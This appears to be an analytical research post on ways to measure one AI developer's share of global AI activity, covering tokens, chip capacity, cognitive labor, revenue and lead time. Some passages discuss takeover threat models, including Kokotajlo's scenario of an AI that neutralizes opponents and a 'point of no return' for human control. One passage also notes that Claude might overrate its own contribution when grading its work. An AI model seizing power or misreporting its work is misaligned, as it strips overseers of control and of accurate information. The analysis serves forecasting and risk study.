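Because company totals are hard to compare, researchers often use data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model and publishes how much use each model gets. This solves some of the problems above because one organization does all the counting on the same day.

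Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how concentrated the use of frontier models was from OpenRouter's figures for 20 July 2026. About a dozen providers shared the market. The largest had a 19% share and the others each had less than 16%, which gives a fairly low score on a standard concentration index.

"Provider" here seems to mean the company that developed a model, not the company that ran it. In the same data, Chinese models with downloadable weights account for about 66% of use and American developers' models for 33%. Anyone with enough chips can run a downloadable model, so many of those requests may have gone to servers outside China. That would help explain how Chinese models could account for two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic when Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute. The 19% therefore measures how popular one developer's models are on OpenRouter,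 and is weak evidence of how many tokens that developer served.

The larger problem is that OpenRouter's users are not representative. People using ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's search summaries don't go through it, and a company that has settled on one developer's models can buy from that developer directly. OpenRouter's customers are more likely to be programmers and small firms that compare models, switch often and care about price. This mix of customers favours cheap downloadable models, so the data probably understate the largest American laboratories' share and make the market look less concentrated than it is. Akimitsu describes the data as a snapshot from one platform, "not a census of model use".

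OpenRouter is also small. Epoch AI cites a study of 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, slightly less than Google processes in a day. The average request in that study had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. This is one reason Epoch assumes 8 input tokens per output token for general use, so OpenRouter's biases also affect some estimates of the world's traffic.

### How many tokens could the world's chips produce?

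An upper bound on the total is the number of tokens the world's chips could produce if they did nothing else. Epoch AI's estimate from May 2026 covers the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, and assumes they all run Kimi K2.6. The estimate appeared in a series of articles that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as informal analyses giving their authors' own views.

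The calculation starts with a rack of 72 chips that serves many users at once. For a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the rack first reads the whole input, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token the chips have to load the entire model, about 500 gigabytes, from memory, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. Over 1,000 tokens this comes to about 870 milliseconds, however many users share the rack. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of loading and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. Chips can load data and calculate at the same time, so the time needed to serve *B* users is whichever is longer:

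time in milliseconds = max(870 + 0.5*B*, 1.5*B*)

With few users, the rack spends most of its time loading the model, so adding users takes almost no extra time. At about 870 users, loading the model takes as long as processing the users' tokens. The rack then writes 870,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or roughly 670,000 a second, and adding more users no longer increases that rate.

Epoch AI compared its theory with 111 test runs of a nearly identical model and found that chips achieved only about 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak memory speed, so it lowered its estimate to 400,000 tokens a second for a rack of the older Blackwell type. Across about 48,000 racks of both types, the estimated total is 20 billion output tokens a second. That total falls to 6 billion when requests have 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million when they have 128,000.

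To compare these figures with companies' totals, we have to add the input back in:

| Input and output per request | Output per second | Input and output per second | Input and output per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 15.6 quadrillion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion | 5.6 quadrillion |

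Counting input narrows the fortyfold range in output to less than threefold. But even the lowest figure is about 13 times Exponential View's estimate of 440 trillion tokens a day, and the highest is 35 times. These figures are too loose a ceiling on the world total to tell us much about any provider's share. Google's share could be a quarter of all tokens or only 1% or 2%.

The spare capacity is also hard to reconcile with Pichai's statement to investors in July that Google was still short of supply. One likely reason is that many chips are used for research and training. Another is that the best models are probably bigger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which costs 7.5 times as much per output token, is significantly larger. Long agent sessions also need much more computing power. Epoch estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily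 as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could produce only 500 million a second at the longest request length. An estimate that subtracted the chips used for research, used the models people actually run and assumed realistic request lengths would give a much lower ceiling, but most of those numbers are private.

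In May, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world could serve from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Google's recent growth looks slower than the growth in demand. Its total rose from 1.3 to 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month between October 2025 and May 2026, a little under fivefold a year, and its API volume grew at about the same rate. If the world's tokens are growing tenfold a year, Google's share is halving every year, although a change in what Google or the outside estimate counts could produce the same result.

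Capacity for agents may be growing faster than the May estimate suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 finding that this capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. The new index behind that finding accounts for memory and communication between chips, which H100e ignores. Two providers with the same number of H100e could therefore serve very different numbers of tokens, and the one with newer chips would probably serve more.

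## How could one actor's share of AI cognitive labor be measured?

AI cognitive labor, the useful mental work that AI systems do, is probably closer to what drives a takeoff than chips or tokens are. But it has no natural unit and companies don't report it, so outsiders have to estimate it from several uncertain inputs.

The simplest formula is:

labor = compute × fraction used for inference × work per unit of compute × quality weight

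Work per unit of compute is the number of standard tasks that one H100e can complete in a set time, such as an hour. The quality weight adjusts for how well the model does them. An actor's share is its own labor divided by the total labor of all actors.

Suppose A has 1.7 million H100e and B has 1.2 million, about what OpenAI and Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Each uses half its compute for inference, and their work is equally good. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that B's models do twice as much work per unit of compute.

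| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100e) | 1,700,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Compute used for inference | 850,000 | 600,000 |
| Work per unit of compute | 1 | 2 |
| Labor | 850,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Share of the pair's compute | 59% | 41% |
| Share of the pair's labor | 41% | 59% |

B would do more of the labor than A with any efficiency advantage above about 1.4, the ratio of A's compute to B's. A could regain the lead by using three-quarters of its compute for inference, which would give it 52% of the labor. So knowing exactly how many chips both companies had wouldn't be enough to tell which did more work.

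### Research or inference

The best evidence on how a developer divides its compute is about OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share the year before. Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that it uses most of its compute for research. If B in the example used only 40% of its compute for inference, its share of the labor would fall from 59% to 53%.

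The split separates serving customers from building models, but AI systems do a lot of work on both sides. When a coding agent repairs an experiment at OpenAI, a model is running, but the company may well count the chips as research. A measure based on customers' use would therefore miss the labor most likely to speed up a takeoff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, which was 62% more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day.

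A developer can also change the split. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects that the resources used to train a model could later run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In the scenario in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which assumes large efficiency gains first, a leading company uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. If anything like this happened, one could infer almost nothing about the leader's share of research labor from the fraction of its compute used for customers.

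### Work per chip

The index behind Epoch's estimate of the growth in agent capacity is a better unit than H100e for the work that agents do. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, designed it to rate a chip by how many agent requests it can serve at once, when each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, reports that the GB300, one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, can do 8 times the agent work of the older H200, a far larger gap than their peak arithmetic rates suggest. It also reports that in mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for this work but only 50% of its peak compute.

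This greatly affects shares. Suppose two developers have the same number of H100e, one with only Blackwell chips and the other with an average mix of everything else. The first would have 73% of their combined capacity for agents. Real fleets are more mixed, and "everything else" combines old Nvidia chips with Google's newest ones, so 73% is an extreme case. The index also leaves out software quality. In real runs of the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the throughput calculated with Li's model.

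Better models and software can make an even larger difference. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer six months ahead on efficiency would do about 3.6 times as much work as its competitors for the same money. Some of the decline comes from cheaper chips, which they can usually buy too, so the advantage per H100e would be smaller.

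Outsiders mostly see the prices developers charge, not the costs of running the models. If Anthropic earns several times what its compute costs, as Patel claims, its prices make its models look much less efficient than they are. This is probably the hardest input to estimate for any particular company.

### Counting digital workers

A more intuitive measure is the number of people it would take to do the same work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) gives a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only tasks that AI can already do.

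The calculation starts with how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 produced each day. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for inference, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day at realistic rates of use. Each token probably takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on ChatGPT's traffic, is 20 trillion, from four billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for the API. Epoch's median estimate was 19 trillion.

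The number of workers is the daily token count divided by the number of tokens a person "processes" in a working day, which is hard to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. Another approach uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches to get its estimate of 7 million workers.

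Estimates based on the brain's computing speed are far lower. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's inference chips were equivalent to about 100,000 people.

These numbers are too uncertain for us to estimate how much work OpenAI's models could do, but most of the uncertainty may cancel out when we calculate a share. If every developer's model needs the same number of tokens to do a day's human work, that number drops out when we divide one developer's labor by everyone's, whether it is 240,000 or 8 million. The developer's share of labor then equals its share of tokens, though the problems with counting tokens remain.

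Differences in how many tokens models need for the same work don't cancel out when calculating a developer's share. If one model needs 100,000 tokens for an hour's work and another needs a million, the same number of tokens represents ten times as much labor from the first model. A useful experiment would run each developer's models on the same tasks and record how many tokens they use per success. Dividing a developer's daily tokens by that number would give its daily labor in completed tasks.

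Agent counts need a fixed standard of work because the same hardware can run many more agents with one model than with another. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the hardware shipped from 2025 through 2027. They projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, converted these into GB300-equivalent chips, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch's estimate is 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

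Suppose one actor ran DeepSeek on a tenth of this hardware, and everyone else ran frontier models on the rest. That actor would have 190 million agents, and everyone else would have 30 to 154 million in total. It would have more than half of the world's agents, but few people would say it did most of the world's AI work.

Both estimates also measure capacity, which may exceed the work actually done. Li and Bye are unsure whether demand will grow fast enough to keep the agents busy. An actor with a large share of capacity could therefore account for a much smaller share of the work done.

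### Which tasks count?

A quality weight has to compare models even when some can do tasks that others can't, and in that case an actor's share depends on how hard the tasks are. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The table shows its estimates for March and October 2026. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which one developer runs the October agents, a rival runs the March agents, and each attempts the same number of tasks.

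| Human time needed | Success in March | Success in October | October developer's share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 67% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 73% |

The share rises with the length of the task, although neither developer's compute has changed. It would be close to 50% on tasks that both agents nearly always complete, and 100% on tasks that only the October agents can do.

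An actor's share of AI cognitive labor is undefined if the standard for counting work is so high that no AI meets it. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it would expect of an employee. If only work of that standard counted, every developer's total would be zero, and each one's share would be zero divided by zero.

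The kind of work matters as well as the difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. A rival's agents might have the reverse pattern. Averaging success rates across kinds of work requires deciding how much each kind is worth.

METR's time horizon, the length of task in skilled human time that a model completes with 50% success, is a natural candidate for the quality weight, but useful work per token isn't proportional to it. A model with a ten-hour horizon and one with a five-hour horizon may be equally useful on ten-minute tasks, while on a ten-hour task the weaker model may be no use at all. The horizon indicates how long tasks can get before the model often fails, but not how much its work on shorter tasks is worth.

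The longest tasks in METR's collection also set a ceiling on the horizon it can measure. Once a model completes most of those tasks, the test can show that its horizon is long but not how long. This is a serious limitation for measuring a takeoff, because the leader would reach the ceiling first, and others would then appear to catch up as they reached it too, even if the leader were still pulling away.

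AI work could also be weighted by the cost of hiring people to do it. In Epoch's example, an hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 from an engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5. Valued at the human price, the task counts the same whichever model does it and however many tokens it uses. This puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, but it can't assign a value to work that no person could do, which would be an increasingly important part of a takeoff.

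No single way of weighting easy and hard tasks is adequate, so it is better to report a developer's share at several levels of difficulty, such as tasks that take people ten minutes, an hour and a day. For example, a developer with an average share of 40% might have 20% of the short tasks and 90% of the long ones. The average would hide that the developer does a modest part of today's AI labor and nearly all of the kind that others can't yet supply.

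### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic measures AI labor inside its own company with an R&D Automation Index. In September 2026, it reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

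Anthropic built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, and that the field has no standard method. Claude might overrate its own contribution or read the records in a way that a researcher who did the work would dispute. Outside evaluators could check its ratings by rating a sample of the same records.

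The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly Claude's contribution grew. The index counts tasks that reach AL4. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them over it in a few months. OpenAI's estimates for two-to-four-hour tasks roughly doubled over a similar period, although the two companies measure different things.

Even a perfectly accurate index would describe only Anthropic. It measures AI's share of Anthropic's own research, and on the same measure a company with five employees and one good agent could score higher than Google. To compare companies, we would also need to know how much research each does. Suppose AI leads 26% of the 1,000 units of research at one laboratory and 10% of the 3,000 units at another. AI then leads 260 units at the first and 300 at the second, even though the second is less automated. The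 index is still useful as an early sign that a company's research is coming to depend less on the size of its staff.

The number of agents at Anthropic looks more impressive than the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Running continuously, they work as many hours as 126,000 people on 40-hour weeks. Epoch roughly guessed in 2025 that all the frontier laboratories together employed about 10,000 people. But people still led or closely directed most of Anthropic's research, so an agent-hour is clearly worth much less than a researcher-hour on the parts that matter most.

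### Should human labor be included?

People still do much of the world's research, so one actor's share of cognitive labor depends on whether the denominator includes human work as well as AI work. If AI did all the research, both denominators would give the same share.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. It estimates that this effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because inference compute grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency of running models about tenfold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Suppose AI starts at 1% of the human total, and one actor has 40% of AI labor throughout:

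| | AI's share of all research labor | Actor's share of AI labor | Actor's share of all research labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| After 1 year | 19% | 40% | 8% |
| After 2 years | 85% | 40% | 34% |
| After 3 years | 99% | 40% | 40% |

The last column leaves out the actor's human staff, but including them would make little difference unless the actor employed a large share of the world's researchers. A measure of AI labor alone would not change even as the actor went from an insignificant contributor to one of the world's most important. A measure of whether a takeoff is local should therefore count human labor as well as AI labor, in both the actor's total and the world's. The AI-only share is still worth reporting alongside it, because it indicates where the combined share is heading. The growth rate of 25-fold a year is extrapolated from trends up to early 2025, and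 the distinction would matter for longer if growth were slower.

An actor's share also depends on which people are counted. Epoch's 7 million digital workers would be a small addition to the world's workforce, which is hundreds of times larger, but they would vastly outnumber the people working on frontier AI. If the question is who controls progress in AI, the denominator should leave out human labor that couldn't contribute to that progress.

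Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2013 about humanity's raw computing power. Seven billion people, each with 100 billion neurons and a thousand times as many synapses firing about 100 times a second, perform nearly 10²⁶ operations a second. Yudkowsky thought this figure greatly overstated how much thinking people can apply to one problem, so an AI with much less computing power might still be able to compete with humanity.

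Most people aren't scientists, and most scientists aren't working on the problem in question. Those who are also need time for sleep, teaching and paperwork. They spend years learning what others already know, whereas a trained AI can be copied. They also have to explain their ideas in speech or writing, and each listener or reader has to work out the idea again from the explanation.

By Yudkowsky's numbers, the brains of 10,000 people at frontier laboratories perform about 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly a millionth of humanity's total. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's inference chips performed 10²⁵ operations a day in 2025, which is about the same rate. The chips may not have done as much research as those people, since an operation on a chip may accomplish much less than one in a brain. But one company's computing power can be negligible beside humanity's and still be comparable to that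 of the people working on a particular problem.

Yudkowsky's evidence that people combine their efforts poorly includes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on each move. The team played far better than its strongest members would have alone, but still lost. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example. He also acknowledged that his broader claim, that science gains little from adding scientists, was a judgment outside his field.

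Hanson usually responds to such arguments by asking why AI would escape the limits that people face. AIs might also have to spend most of their effort earning the money for their chips. Yudkowsky answered that an AI well ahead of its competitors could earn enough with a small part of its compute and use the rest for research. He may be right, but his answer assumes the local takeoff that a measure of labor is supposed to detect. If many AIs were about equally capable, competition would push down what each could earn, leaving less for research.

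AI labor may also combine poorly. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by how well a project can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Suppose progress grows with the square root of labor. An actor with ten times as much labor as its nearest rival would then make only about three times as much progress, so it would do 91% of the pair's work but make 76% of their progress. Speed might help more than numbers. A million copies at 50 times human speed supply the same labor as 50 million at human speed, but they can finish a long chain of dependent steps in a fiftieth of the time.

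## What share of economic output does one AI developer account for?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at about 0.07% of world output and OpenAI's at about 0.04%. Much of that money went to the companies that supply their compute. The value Anthropic itself added was about 0.03% of world output, and OpenAI's may have been close to zero.

Measuring a developer's share of output avoids the main difficulty of measuring its share of cognitive labor, because customers have already put a price on the work. But dividing the developer's revenue by world GDP is an easy way to get the share wrong.

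### Revenue, value added and world product

Revenue is everything a company's customers pay it. Value added is revenue minus what the company buys from other companies to make its product. A country's GDP is roughly the sum of the value added by everyone producing there, and world product is the sum of all countries' GDPs.

Suppose a developer rents $60 of compute from a cloud company and uses it to sell $100 of tokens to a bank. The developer added $40 of value, and the cloud company added the other $60, ignoring its own suppliers. Dividing the developer's revenue by world GDP credits the developer with the cloud company's $60. Doing the same for the cloud company counts that $60 again, so the shares of all companies calculated this way would add up to far more than 100%.

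Real AI companies are even more entangled. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. A customer's dollar can therefore pass through Amazon to Anthropic and then return to Amazon as rent for chips.

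### What the two developers earn

A fast-growing company's revenue is usually given as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic disclosed its run rate before it listed its shares in November 2026. It was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Press reports in August had put it above $65 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to unaudited accounts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

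OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so estimates of its revenue rely on leaks. In late September, Axios's *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing people familiar with the company's finances. That now looks too high. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* gives third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, based on one unnamed person. If sales grew steadily through the quarter, September's sales would come to about $46 billion a year. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* cites a later report that OpenAI ended November at an annual rate of $50 billion, roughly the same as in September. Axios's sources may have been using a broader definition of recurring revenue.

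The last column divides each figure by world GDP in 2025, which was $118 trillion according to World Bank data cited in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

| Developer | Measure | Annual rate | Who says so | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Third-quarter revenue, times four | $68 billion | The company | 0.06% |
| Anthropic | Run rate, end of October | $81 billion | The company | 0.07% |
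| OpenAI | Recurring revenue, late September | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources | 0.06% |
| OpenAI | Third-quarter revenue, times four | $40 billion | An unnamed source | 0.03% |
| OpenAI | Run rate, end of November | $50 billion | A press report | 0.04% |

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue equals about 0.11% of world GDP. This figure excludes Google's income from Gemini, which is mixed in with its search, advertising and cloud businesses. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of the six leading Chinese developers at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined.

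The two leaders also calculate revenue differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes it look larger relative to companies that report net revenue. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud marketplace that keeps $20, the gross figure is $100 and the net figure is $80. With a 20% cut on 48% of its sales, Anthropic's net revenue would be about 10% lower than its gross revenue, which wouldn't change the ranking.

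### Subtracting the compute

Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute, leaving $7.4 billion, or 45% of revenue. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, leaving $7 billion, or 41%. At those percentages, a revenue run rate of $81 billion implies value added of about $35 billion a year, or 0.03% of world GDP. The true figure is somewhat lower because Anthropic also buys things other than compute.

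Value added can move very differently from revenue. Grandhi reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, which implies value added of about $6 billion after paying for compute. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47%, but value added grew by only about a sixth. Rijo quotes Anthropic's explanation that $5 billion of its compute was on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. A larger share of revenue therefore went to the owners of the chips. In early 2025, when Anthropic earned 40 cents per dollar of compute, its value added by this method was negative.

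OpenAI's share of economic output, measured by value added (revenue minus purchases from other companies), was negative for 2025 as a whole. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, uses leaked accounts to put OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, with close to half of the costs paid to Microsoft. OpenAI thus paid Microsoft more than it earned from all its customers. In the third quarter of 2026, it lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so its costs were about $21 billion. If about half of that again went to other companies, its value added was roughly zero.

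A company with a billion users can have a negative share of world output here because the calculation treats research as a running cost. National accounts treat research that a company does for itself as an investment, like a machine it builds for its own factory. They count the resulting asset as output, valued at about what it cost to make, which cancels out the compute used to make it. Anthropic spent only $2.4 billion on compute to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that alone leaves 85% of revenue, which would put Anthropic at roughly 0.06% of world GDP instead of 0.03%.

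Owning chips instead of renting them also raises a developer's value added. Statisticians subtract rent as a purchased input, but they count a chip purchase as investment and don't subtract wear and tear from *gross* domestic product. If Anthropic bought the chips it now rents, its measured share of output would jump, although its AI would be no better. This makes it hard to compare Anthropic with Google, which owns its chips.

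### The case for output

Output does have advantages as a measure. Auditors check annual accounts and listed companies must publish them, so the figures are much firmer than estimates of chips or digital workers. Revenue also shows that someone found the work worth paying for, although not always for the obvious reason. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, and Mint thinks they probably included other laboratories training their models on Claude's answers.

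Output is also the quantity that economists try to explain with theories of growth. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which AI speeds up growth by taking over tasks from people. In the model, if AI also automates the production of ideas, income per person becomes infinite in a finite time. Researchers can also use output to compare a developer with a country, including the leading powers of the past.

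Carvalho worries about a case that the growth models leave out, an "AI black hole" in which a few AI companies absorb a large part of the world economy, including energy and logistics, while GDP stagnates or shrinks because people lose their jobs and skills. He considers this an unlikely extreme. But it shows that a developer's share can rise because the rest of the economy is shrinking, so we need to know total output as well as the share.

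### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argues that GDP is a poor guide to an AI takeoff because faster growth is an effect of AI's abilities and may come too late. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This loss is also an effect of AI's abilities, but perhaps of different ones and after a different delay, and nobody has shown that it should happen at the same time as faster growth.

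He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first:

- The skills needed to win a political or military struggle may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole economy.
- New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI has to be cheaper than people to replace them in most jobs, but one that costs a million dollars a day could still be the power behind a political faction.
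- Building factories, testing products and displacing established companies takes years. Cortés conquered Mexico in two.
- Rival powers might hoard their best AI instead of selling it.

A million dollars a day is about 0.0003% of world GDP, so the AI in his second example would be too small to show up in any measure of output.

Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't accelerate much until around 1850.

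In one of his scenarios, the takeoff is very local. A government joins forces with a leading technology company, takes over the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralizes its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, so world output grows gradually enough to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

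### The replies

A commenter challenged the historical example, arguing that data for the leading countries did show something unusual happening before Europe's dominance was complete. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, which was already very fast for the time. The world's population grew by 0.09% and 0.18% a year over the same periods.

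Kokotajlo first replied that an observer would have noticed a new era of growth only around 1700. After looking at longer periods, he conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, because growth should speed up there first. He still thought it plausible that the decisive events would come before the growth.

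The two may not have disagreed much. The commenter wouldn't be surprised if American output doubled in 15 years and then again in the next 7, with the world already becoming very strange during the second doubling.

I think the commenter's point is even stronger for a single company. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 12 times its level a year earlier, but the increase was far too small to notice in world GDP. A developer's share of output can therefore provide a warning years before growth statistics do, as long as the developer sells what it makes.

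Another commenter suggested watching share prices, since investors try to anticipate future profits. Kokotajlo thought AI companies' shares were a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not great. Anthropic's market value reached nearly $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. That was about 22 times its run rate. But a price that high could mean either that investors expect Anthropic to dominate or that they expect several winners in an enormous market, with Anthropic among them.

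### When a powerful developer sells little

A developer that keeps its best systems for itself can look small when measured by revenue. About 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has been doubling roughly every month. None of this in-house use counts as revenue. If a laboratory moved half of its customers' compute to research, its sales might fall by half while its lead grew.

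Falling prices cause a similar error. If a developer cuts its prices by 75% and its customers use three times as much, its revenue falls by a quarter. If a developer passed on the whole 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of AI performance, it would have to sell 13 times as much of the same work to keep its revenue constant. OpenAI's revenue was flat between September and November, after what The Straits Times calls aggressive price cuts. Press reports attribute this to a disappointing new model, but we can't tell from revenue alone whether use stalled or prices fell.

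Free use also adds very little to a developer's measured share of output. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, and OpenAI's advertising revenue is still small.

### How fast would a developer have to grow?

Suppose a developer's share of world output is *s*, its revenue grows at a rate *g* each year, and the world economy grows at a rate *w*. After *T* years its share is:

new share = *s* × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *w*))ᵀ

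If the world economy grows by 5% a year in dollars, this is how many percentage points faster a developer would have to grow to reach 10%:

| Starting point | Share now | To reach 10% in 5 years | To reach 10% in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue ($81 billion) | 0.07% | 179 points a year | 68 points a year |
| OpenAI's revenue ($50 billion) | 0.04% | 208 points a year | 76 points a year |
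| Anthropic's value added (about $35 billion) | 0.03% | 231 points a year | 83 points a year |

For Anthropic's revenue to reach 10% of world GDP in five years, it would have to grow by 184% a year, almost tripling every year. It is currently growing faster than that. It grew 47% in the third quarter, and if that pace continued, it would more than quadruple in a year and reach 10% of world GDP in a little over three years. But it grew 144% in the previous quarter, so growth is slowing quickly.

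Forecasters expect Anthropic's revenue growth to slow further. Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research, whose estimates appear in *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on an investor website, expects revenue to rise from $53 billion in 2026 to $505 billion in 2030. That is growth of 76% a year, close to the rate needed to reach 10% of world GDP in ten years. Anthropic's revenue would still be only a third of 1% of world GDP in 2030, and it would have to keep growing at that rate until about 2037 to reach 10%.

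The five-year path looks especially hard because of the compute it would require. In 2031, 10% of world GDP would be about $15 trillion. Anthropic earned about $1.70 per dollar of compute in the third quarter. At that ratio, it would have to spend almost $9 trillion a year on compute to earn $15 trillion, many times what the whole industry spends now. Its value added would be only about 4% of world GDP, and most of the other 6% would go to the companies that supplied the chips.

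## How many months ahead is the leading developer?

Anthropic probably had the most capable AI model on the market in late November 2026, with OpenAI at most about four months behind. In September, OpenAI had been ahead by roughly two months.

A developer's lead in months measures ability directly, so it can grow while the developer's sales stay small. But the two ways to calculate it often give different results.

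### Two ways to count the months

One way to measure the lead is to subtract the date the leader reached a certain score from the date the follower reached the same score. This requires no assumptions about how fast AI is improving, but it can't be used until the follower has reached that score.

The other way is to divide the gap between two current scores by the rate at which the best score rises:

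lead in months = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) / points gained per year

This gives an answer immediately, but the answer is really a forecast. It assumes that the follower will improve at the usual rate.

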